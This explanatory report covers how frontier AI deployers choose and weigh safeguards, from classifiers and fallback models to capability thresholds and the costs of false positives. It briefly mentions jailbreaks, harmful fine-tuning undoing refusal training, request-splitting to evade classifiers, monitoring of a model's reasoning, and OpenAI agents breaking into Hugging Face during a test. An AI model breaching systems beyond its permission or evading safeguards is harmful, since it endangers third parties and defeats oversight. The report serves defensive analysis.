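# How safety interventions for frontier AI models are chosen and adopted

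## The safety interventions a deployer can choose from

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in late 2026. A deployer is any organisation that offers such a model to users, whether it developed the model itself or built a product on someone else's. Deployers can reduce harm by changing the model, the software around it or the terms on which people may use it. These changes are called safety interventions, and those in force in a live product are called safeguards. Choosing among interventions is hard mainly because harmful and harmless users often ask for the same thing. Most of what the public knows about how companies choose comes from the companies themselves.

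Some requests are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", meaning flaws that let an outsider misuse a program. The request would be worded the same whether the user owns the program and wants to patch it or copied it from a company they plan to break into.

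How much the ambiguity matters depends on the deployer's threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what the AI model adds. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophes that OpenAI's cyber safeguards must prevent: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs, so a student checking a homework website is of little concern.

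Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers (separate models that judge whether a request or answer falls in a forbidden category) to sort cyber requests into four groups. Ransomware is prohibited use. Exploit development and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, are high-risk dual use. Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and fixing a known flaw is benign. A request like "Find vulnerabilities in my code" can be low-risk or high-risk. Anthropic treats it as high-risk if other widely available models could not find the flaw, which may be hard to know before the model has looked.

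Any safeguard will make mistakes. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard flags or blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Over-refusal is the tendency of a model or safeguard to decline requests it should have answered. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, as OpenAI's biology tests show. Astra scored 0.998 for safe handling of severe requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 0.978 for answering benign requests, down from 0.989. If the scores for benign requests are shares of requests, over-refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

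### Before the request arrives

Developers can intervene earliest in the training data, using keyword filters or classifiers to remove documents on attack methods so that the model never learns them. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the practices of its member AI developers, describes severe limits to this approach. Removing all dual-use material would badly degrade the model for legitimate work. For example, a model that had read nothing about software flaws would be as little use to the owner of the code as to an attacker. Even after filtering, a model can piece together dangerous abilities from harmless parts, and a user can paste in the missing knowledge. The team that runs the initial training controls the filter, and changing it means training the model again.

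Developers then train the model's behaviour by showing it examples of good answers and refusals or by rewarding the answers that people or other AI systems prefer. A model trained this way might help with the code review and refuse to steal a password. The training is fairly shallow. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples undid it, and users can get past it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. But the training does improve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

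Fine-tuning teams are responsible for behaviour training, and changing the trained behaviour normally takes a new round of training. OpenAI has partly avoided this delay by training Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard one permits. It switches on the stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher-risk.

### While the system handles the request

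Deployers can also give the model instructions through a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the user's words. A product team can edit it in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that immediately adds further instructions when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware. In both cases, the instructions only work if the model follows them.

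Input and output classifiers check what goes into the main model and what comes out, and can block either regardless of how the model itself behaves. On Anthropic's recent models they check everything the model reads, including files and web results, so a request to review code could trigger a classifier because of a file the user never opened. OpenAI uses a cascade for Astra, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics and passes them to a slower model that can block the answer. The team that runs safeguards usually owns these classifiers and can change a threshold without touching the main model. Training a classifier to better distinguish what to block from what to allow is slower and, according to Anthropic, takes repeated attempts.

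An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal numerical states instead of its text. When OpenAI's version detects a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. Probes take little compute to run and are quick to retrain, but safeguards staff have to retrain them for each new model. A company that reaches the model only through the developer's API, the interface outside software uses to call the model, cannot add a probe because it has no access to those states.

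A deployer can refuse a request that triggers a safeguard, or send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Early in 2026, OpenAI routed suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety* page. Anthropic uses fallback for several subjects. According to its page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 will scan source code for flaws, but requests to scan compiled programs or write exploits may be sent to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and can continue. OpenAI now also lets some users choose between waiting for extra safety checks and retrying with a faster, weaker model.

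Fallback to a weaker model makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. It protects people only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. Safeguards and product teams have to run it together, since the safeguards team decides what triggers it and the product team decides what the user sees. Deployers can change the trigger or the substitute model without retraining the main model.

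A deployer can also restrict what a model is able to do, which may matter more than what it says. Many models now act as agents that run code, browse and operate other software. An agent that can read a repository but cannot reach the internet can find a flaw but can't try it out on a stranger's server. OpenAI lets users of its coding agent choose which sites the agent may visit for each project. Anthropic's prelaunch tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer showed that it could help spammers, so the company added a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Product teams usually control these permissions and can change them quickly, for one account or for all of them.

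### Around the user and the product

An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look acceptable. Account monitoring is meant to detect this pattern. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then examines the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI gives it a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, tighten blocking or impose a ban. Enforcement staff can act on an account within the day, but OpenAI concedes that this is "a coarse tool" and may catch people doing valuable defensive work.

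Verified access loosens safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the deployer has checked. The owner of the code in the example could apply and then get help that a stranger would not. Some limits still apply. For example, the ordinary application to Anthropic's programme for security professionals does not unlock prohibited uses such as ransomware. Policy and safeguards staff tend to run these schemes, which take considerable time to set up and then some time for each applicant.

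Finally, a deployer can delay, restrict or halt a model's release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, then released it with different levels of access. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government. Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

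Reports of such decisions need careful reading because they can disagree about what was delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presented Anthropic's decision of November 2026 as a delayed release. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and KTVU's account both describe a delay to pre-training, the first stage of building a model. Postponing training differs from withholding a finished model because it takes no existing product away from users. A company's leadership can make either decision overnight.

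### How the list compares with the Frontier Model Forum's

The Forum sorts mitigations into five classes: capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and support for the wider ecosystem. Developers rarely publish how long a change takes or who owns it, so the times and most of the owners below are inferred from what each change involves.

| Intervention | What it acts on | Time to change | Usual owner | Forum's class |
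|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | What the model knows | Months | Pre-training team | Capability limitation |
| Training behaviour | How the model responds | Weeks to months | Fine-tuning team | Behavioural alignment |
| System instructions | The context of a conversation | Hours | Product team, with safeguards staff | No clear place |
| Input and output classifiers | Text going in and out | Hours for a threshold, weeks for retraining | Safeguards team | Detection and intervention |
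| Activation probes | The model's internal states | Days, and again for each new model | Safeguards team, with researchers | Detection and intervention |
| Fallback | Which model answers | Days | Safeguards and product teams | Detection and intervention |
| Account monitoring and bans | A user's pattern of use | Hours to days | Enforcement staff | Detection and intervention |
| Limits on tools or features | What the model can reach and do | Hours to days | Product team | Access control |
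| Verified access | Who gets looser safeguards | Months to set up, days per applicant | Policy and safeguards staff | Access control |
| Delaying or withholding release | Whether anyone can use the model | Immediate | Leadership | Partly access control |

The fit is good but not perfect. System instructions shape behaviour without any training, so they don't fit neatly into one class. Staged release counts as access control, but the Forum treats the decision to go ahead at all as a separate step, taken after a developer has judged the risk that remains after its mitigations. The table also has no row for the Forum's ecosystem support class, which covers helping other people defend themselves, for instance by sharing information about threats, and changes nothing in the deployer's own product. OpenAI's reports to software maintainers about the previously unknown flaws that Astra found in testing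 seem to belong in that class.

The Forum also lists human review, which can judge unclear cases better than software but is slow and somewhat reduces privacy. Simple scanning tools can catch insecure patterns in code that a model writes. "Unlearning" tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, though the Forum warns that modest retraining may restore it. The report, from June 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour, so it is a poor guide to safeguards for other risks, such as conversations about self-harm.

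### Broad and narrow settings

After choosing a type of intervention, a deployer still has to decide how much it should cover. The options range from blanket caution to targeted safeguards. Blanket caution restricts a whole subject, feature or group of users because some uses could be harmful. A deployer might, for example, decline every question about software vulnerabilities. A targeted safeguard addresses a specified harm and sets its limits using evidence about that harm. It might block only working exploits for flaws that tests show no other available model can find.

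Most real safeguards fall between narrow targeting and blanket caution. Opus 5 distinguishes source code from compiled programs, which is a fairly narrow line. It presumably works as a rough guide to ownership, since people usually have the source code of their own software. Fable 5 is closer to blanket caution, at least in biology. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic calls its blocks "intentionally broad" and advises professional biologists against using the model for research. Classifiers, bans and delayed releases can each fall almost anywhere in this range.

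### Who takes part in the decision

Safety researchers develop the methods and estimate how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. A separate team usually runs the safeguards day to day. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. It writes the usage policy, but it works with the fine-tuning teams on changes to the model's training. Even inside one company, the people who spot a problem may need someone else to fix it.

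Product teams are responsible for making the product useful, and other staff have to sell it. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. The cybersecurity customers it wants are likely to send the kind of request that worries safety staff.

Leadership makes the final decision. For Astra, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient for launch. The group and the leaders both used an internal report containing details that OpenAI withholds from the public because attackers could use them.

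Outside testers provide evidence but don't decide which safeguards to adopt. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%. This is the same tradeoff found in OpenAI's own biology tests, but somewhat steeper, which makes it more believable. However, OpenAI published the figures itself, in its system card.

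Companies that build on the model inherit many of these choices and have to configure some of them themselves. Anthropic's fallback works automatically in its own apps, but API customers must set it up, and until they do, a blocked request stops. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole application. A company must apply separately to Anthropic before it can extend verified cyber access beyond its internal work. Updates can also reach these companies late. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, the change went first to its own apps and platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow.

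## Deciding which harms need a safeguard

A deployer can't build a safeguard against every harm, so it has to decide which harms need one before it compares interventions. It usually starts by writing a threat model, then estimates the model's uplift (how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools), judges how severe and how likely the harm is, and sets the level of protection. Help with biological weapons is a useful example because companies have published thresholds for it and researchers have studied it in a real laboratory. It is also a hard case because there have been few attacks to learn from.

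### From a threat model to a level of protection

The threat model has to specify the attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, describes two. One is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known kind of weapon. The other is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, trying to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The novice needs a model to provide skills that many professionals have, while the team already has those skills and needs the expertise of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

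The deployer then lists the steps of the attack and works out how much the model would help with each. Someone who wants to use a virus has to choose it, obtain materials, produce it, check that it works and spread it. Excellent advice on choosing a virus adds little if the attacker always fails to produce the virus.

Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary that quotes the company's thresholds. For the well-funded team, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed as AI improves. Anthropic's cyber classifiers instead use a moving baseline, the flaws that other widely available models can already find. A moving baseline works well for measuring what one release adds.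 But if every company used only this kind, each could correctly find that its new model added little to what rivals already offered, while the total danger kept growing.

Severity and likelihood come next. A rough estimate of the harm a model adds is:

added deaths per year = serious attempts per year × chance of success without the model × (uplift − 1) × deaths per success

Suppose novices make ten serious attempts a year, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a success kills a million people. Without the model, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. An uplift of 1.4 adds 400 deaths a year, and an uplift of 2 adds 1,000. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good data on the number of attempts, which matters as much as the uplift. The formula also assumes that the model doesn't increase the number of attempts. Still, the example shows why a deployer might worry about a modest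 uplift to a very unlikely attack.

The level of protection then depends on whom the safeguard has to stop. For the novice, Anthropic promises to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming (having people or programs try to defeat the safeguard), rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security against model theft. For the well-funded team, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen one. Anthropic itself promises less than this. It guarantees protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which is about the same minimum as for the novice, but it will apply them to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

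### How company frameworks turn the evidence into duties

The main developers have published frameworks that set out in advance what they must do if a model can do certain things, rather than repeating this reasoning from scratch for each model as its launch date approaches. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer must apply mitigations only if its tests show that the model crosses a capability threshold.

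OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as relevant only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Many real harms don't meet all five criteria. OpenAI handles persuasion through other rules and investigations, and keeps nuclear and radiological risks on a list for further research, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

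Within each tracked area, OpenAI has two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can develop working exploits, without human help, for previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

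In its system cards, Anthropic calls its threshold for the novice CB-1 and its threshold for the well-funded team CB-2. The current policy has two more thresholds, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for AI that automates research. It has none for cyberattacks, so the cyber classifiers on Anthropic's models aren't based on a threshold in this policy. Companies often adopt safeguards that their frameworks don't require.

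Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, which mark the point where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts. In the September 2025 version, the level for biological and similar weapons concerns models that could help attackers with low to medium resources, so it falls somewhere between CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind also sets an earlier alert point to give itself time to prepare.

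All of these thresholds are qualitative. OpenAI's depends on what counts as "meaningful" help, and Anthropic's on what counts as "significantly" helping. Anthropic says that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show whether a model has crossed its threshold. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. So a company can use a framework to settle some questions early, but people with a stake in the answer still decide the most important one, which is whether the model has crossed the threshold.

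### What Anthropic's policy changed in February 2026

That stake grows as the duty becomes more demanding. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build them in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge.

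The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. ASL-3 protections are in the first group. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic also removed the categories for radiological and nuclear risks, without giving a reason in the policy.

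Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, and that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports another argument. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. A strict duty to act when a threshold is crossed can therefore distort a company's judgement of whether a model has crossed it.

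The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

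In return, Anthropic has committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to explain what risk remains after safeguards and why the benefits justify it. If the argument relies heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, have to approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a non-binding roadmap of safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic says it achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early.

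The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. His later post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covers a similar complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, and Dario Amodei's reply. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited costly steps the company had taken anyway, including its aggressive biology filtering. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. They still worry that Anthropic is largely assessing its own work.

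How much was lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which Williams and Freund already thought unlikely. If they were right, the pledge mostly provided false reassurance. Otherwise, Risk Reports are a poor substitute, because Anthropic can publish one that admits to a high risk and still release the model. Anthropic can still choose to stop, as it did when it postponed pre-training in November 2026. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The policy does not require Anthropic to make the same choice next time.

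### Acting when a company can't rule a capability out

Thresholds are easiest to apply to weak models. If a model fails simple biology questions, the company can safely conclude that it won't help a novice build a weapon. Once a model passes every such test, the company can no longer rule this out, but passing doesn't show that anyone could use the model to cause a disaster. Companies increasingly have to decide what to do with models in this position.

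OpenAI has several times acted as though its models had crossed the threshold. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching High capability in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it made the same kind of decision about GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

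Astra is the clearest case because OpenAI quickly settled whether to classify its cyber capability as Critical. On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert advice, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's written reasoning wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level.

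The precaution had been in place for 25 days when OpenAI had enough evidence to make a firm judgement, which supported the precaution. That is a good result, but one case is little evidence of how often such precautions turn out to be necessary, and OpenAI made both the early and the firm judgement itself. Acting early also meant pausing work and running new monitoring, whose computing overhead Constantin (2026) put at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In that breach, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Astra was not involved, but the breach had already shown that an unreleased model can do damage.

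OpenAI has since moved further towards asking for proof of safety instead of proof of danger. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it delays a model if the argument is incomplete.

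Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the revised threshold because of what it expects from future models. A document from the day before says that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. The revised threshold covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects, so the company can meet it before any particular model does.

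### What a laboratory trial found about uplift

Better evidence would make these precautions less necessary. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to provide some in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make carried a fluorescent protein.

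The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. This was the right design for deciding whether a safeguard is needed, because classifiers would have hidden some of the help a model can give.

The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models completed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with some of the work. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also grew cells about six days sooner, but did worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

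Too few people finished for the main comparison to be informative. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. At the actual rate, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If success at one task were a fair guide to success at a whole attack, which it may not be, that interval would mean anything from 260 fewer to 1,620 more expected deaths a year in the invented example above.

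This trial does not show that later models need no precautions. Most of the models it used date from before August 2025, and the participants had only four hours of training with them. The models' errors in DNA sequences were a serious obstacle in the trial, and later models may make fewer of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides almost no evidence about CB-2, because a well-funded team of biologists has little in common with a group of novices.

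The trial is not good evidence that precaution is needed, either. The planned comparison found no benefit from AI assistance. The more alarming estimate comes from an analysis that the researchers devised afterwards, and its interval is also consistent with no effect. A deployer that wants to restrict a 2026 model needs to justify this with tests of that model. The trial does show that high scores on biology tests can coexist with little success in the laboratory, so a deployer should be wary of treating those scores as a measure of uplift.

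### Acting before proof and waiting for evidence

The main argument for acting early is that some mistakes can't be undone. A deployer can loosen a classifier that blocks too much biology the next month, but it can't reverse a pandemic that resulted from blocking too little. Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that waited for a trial before adding each safeguard would always be responding to risks measured on an older model.

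Amodei, one of the best-known defenders of this position, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including the safeguards they build and whether they hold a model back "when something looks wrong". Holding a model back on that basis requires much less than proof. Amodei also runs a company that profits from selling these models, which gives him some reason to want a reputation for safety, although a delay of at least six weeks is an expensive way to gain that reputation.

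On the other side, Hong and colleagues say that biosecurity policy has so far relied mainly on theoretical projections and should instead adapt to the results of continuous testing with real people, though they don't oppose early safeguards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that drastic measures against speculative risks could make things worse, and that governments should put more effort into reducing uncertainty and making society resilient. The drawbacks of precaution are easier to see than its benefits, because biologists notice when a classifier blocks their harmless questions, but nobody can point to an attack that it prevented.

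In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that warnings about hypothetical future AI distract from harms that companies are already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Company frameworks are open to this criticism because they cover only severe harms. Anthropic says that its other policies address less severe harms, but it doesn't have to weigh the remaining risk of those harms in a Risk Report.

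Much of this disagreement goes away once people specify the harm. If spammers misuse a model, the deployer will see it in account data within days and can measure whether a safeguard helps, so there is little reason to restrict a whole feature in advance. Biological weapons are different because the first clear evidence might be an attack. A company can defensibly act there because it "cannot rule out" the harm, especially if it says which tests would change its mind and runs them soon. Without those tests, it could use the phrase to justify almost any restriction indefinitely, since no test can fully rule out a rare catastrophe.

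## Comparing safeguards by the risk they remove and the cost they impose

A deployer that has decided to guard against a harm can usually choose among several interventions, so it has to estimate how much risk each would remove and what burdens each would impose. Some of these burdens fall on users and are easy to leave out because they never appear in the deployer's accounts.

### The costs to count

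| Cost | How it arises | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Classifiers and monitors run alongside the main model | Share of the computing that the main model uses |
| Delay to the user | A check has to finish before the answer appears | Seconds added to typical and slow answers |
| False positives | The safeguard blocks harmless requests | Harmless requests blocked per day, and what each user loses |
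| Lost features | The deployer removes or limits a tool | Tasks that users can no longer finish |
| Engineering time | Staff build, test and maintain the safeguard | Staff-weeks, including rework for each new model |
| Privacy | Software or staff read and keep more conversations | Who can read what, and for how long |
| Launch delay | A model or feature waits for the safeguard | Days of delay, and what users and the company lose each day |

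OpenAI has disclosed some of the burdens of the protections it added in the summer of 2026. The 20% overhead of its new monitoring is a share of the computing it monitors, and OpenAI says the figure varies substantially between kinds of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company didn't reveal how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total overhead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also mentions substantial engineering work, and many Astra workloads that stayed on hold while staff moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI gave no figures for false positives, lost features or privacy. Most of these protections apply to models in development, so the numbers are a poor guide to the burden a safeguard would impose in a product.

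Some costs are one-off and others recur with every request, so the best choice of safeguard can depend on how much traffic a product has. If a classifier takes $365,000 of engineering time and lasts a year, it costs $1,000 a day. An extra hundredth of a cent of computing per request costs the same on a product with 10 million requests a day. A small company with 10,000 requests a day would pay only $1 a day for the computing but might not be able to afford the engineers.

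False positives can also make people less safe. If a classifier stops a hospital's security staff from finding a flaw in their own software, an attacker may find it first. A deployer that counts only the attacks its classifier blocks will therefore overestimate how much risk the classifier removes.

### The frontier of available trade-offs

Suppose a deployer is comparing three classifiers for cyber requests. The numbers here are invented. A broad classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. A narrow classifier catches 85% and blocks 0.05%. An older classifier catches 80% and blocks 0.5%.

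The deployer can reject the older classifier immediately, because the narrow one catches more harmful requests and blocks fewer harmless ones. Neither of the remaining two options beats the other on both measures, so both are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no available alternative improves safety or usefulness without reducing the other.

A deployer can give up some usefulness for safety, which moves it along the frontier between the two, or push the frontier outward with a better technique. Researchers at Anthropic found that one such technique, activation probes, can match a small separate classifier with almost no extra computation. Better techniques are less contentious because nobody has to give up usefulness or safety, though developing them takes research effort.

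A deployer can't use the frontier to choose among the remaining options. Usefulness also combines all seven costs in the table, and the more of them a deployer counts separately, the fewer options it can reject. The deployer still has to decide, for example, how many blocked users are worth one prevented attack.

### A worked example with rare attacks

Suppose the product receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. On an average day, the broad classifier blocks 9.5 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, while the narrow classifier blocks 8.5 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. The broad classifier therefore blocks one more harmful request a day, but also about 95,000 more harmless ones.

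Harmful requests are so rare that even a classifier with a small error rate blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Only about one in 10,500 requests that the broad classifier blocks is harmful, compared with one in 590 for the narrow one. Whether a 1% false positive rate is acceptable therefore depends on how rare attacks are.

If the other costs are equal, the broad classifier is better only if the expected harm of one missed request is more than 95,000 times the cost of one false positive. More generally, it is better when:

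harm of a missed request ÷ cost of a false positive > extra harmless requests blocked ÷ extra harmful requests blocked

Suppose each false positive costs a user 10 cents' worth of time and annoyance. With 10 harmful requests a day, the broad classifier is worth it if a missed request does more than $9,500 of harm on average. The table shows how the better choice changes with the number of harmful requests and the harm each one does.

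| Harmful requests per day | Break-even harm | $500 of harm each | $5,000 each | $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95,000 | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| 10 | $9,500 | Narrow | Narrow | Broad |
| 100 | $950 | Narrow | Broad | Broad |
| 1,000 | $95 | Broad | Broad | Broad |

The broad classifier can be the right choice even for fairly mild harms if they are common enough, but it may not be worth using against a serious harm that hardly anyone attempts. The cost of a false positive matters just as much. If fallback to a weaker model cuts that cost from 10 cents to 1 cent, the break-even harm at 10 harmful requests a day falls from $9,500 to $950, so the broad classifier becomes the better choice at $5,000 of harm per request.

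The broad classifier should be compared with the narrow one as well as with no classifier, because the narrow one already provides most of the protection. Compared with no classifier, the broad one looks worthwhile once a missed request does about $1,050 of harm, since it blocks roughly 10,500 harmless requests for each harmful one. But if a missed request does $5,000 of harm, the narrow classifier has the larger net benefit. It prevents $42,500 of harm a day at a cost of $500, leaving $42,000, while the broad one prevents $47,500 at a cost of $10,000, leaving $37,500.

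The calculation is much less helpful for catastrophes. Suppose a missed biology request has a one in a billion chance of leading to a million deaths, and the deployer values each life at $10 million. The expected harm is $10,000, so the broad classifier is barely worth using. If the chance is one in 10 billion, the expected harm is $1,000 and the narrow classifier is clearly better. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart with current evidence. The calculation does at least show where people disagree, which is often over the probability of a catastrophe and not the quality of the classifier.

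This example also assumes that attackers give up after one attempt. If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past the narrow classifier within 5 tries and past the broad one within 14. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures. Still, a higher catch rate gives account monitoring more time to notice a persistent attacker, so the simple calculation may understate the value of a higher catch rate.

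### Why layers have to be compared together

Deployers usually run several safeguards at once, so the value of a new one depends on what the others already catch. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, the same share as with one safeguard.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than a single layer that fails 1% of the time.

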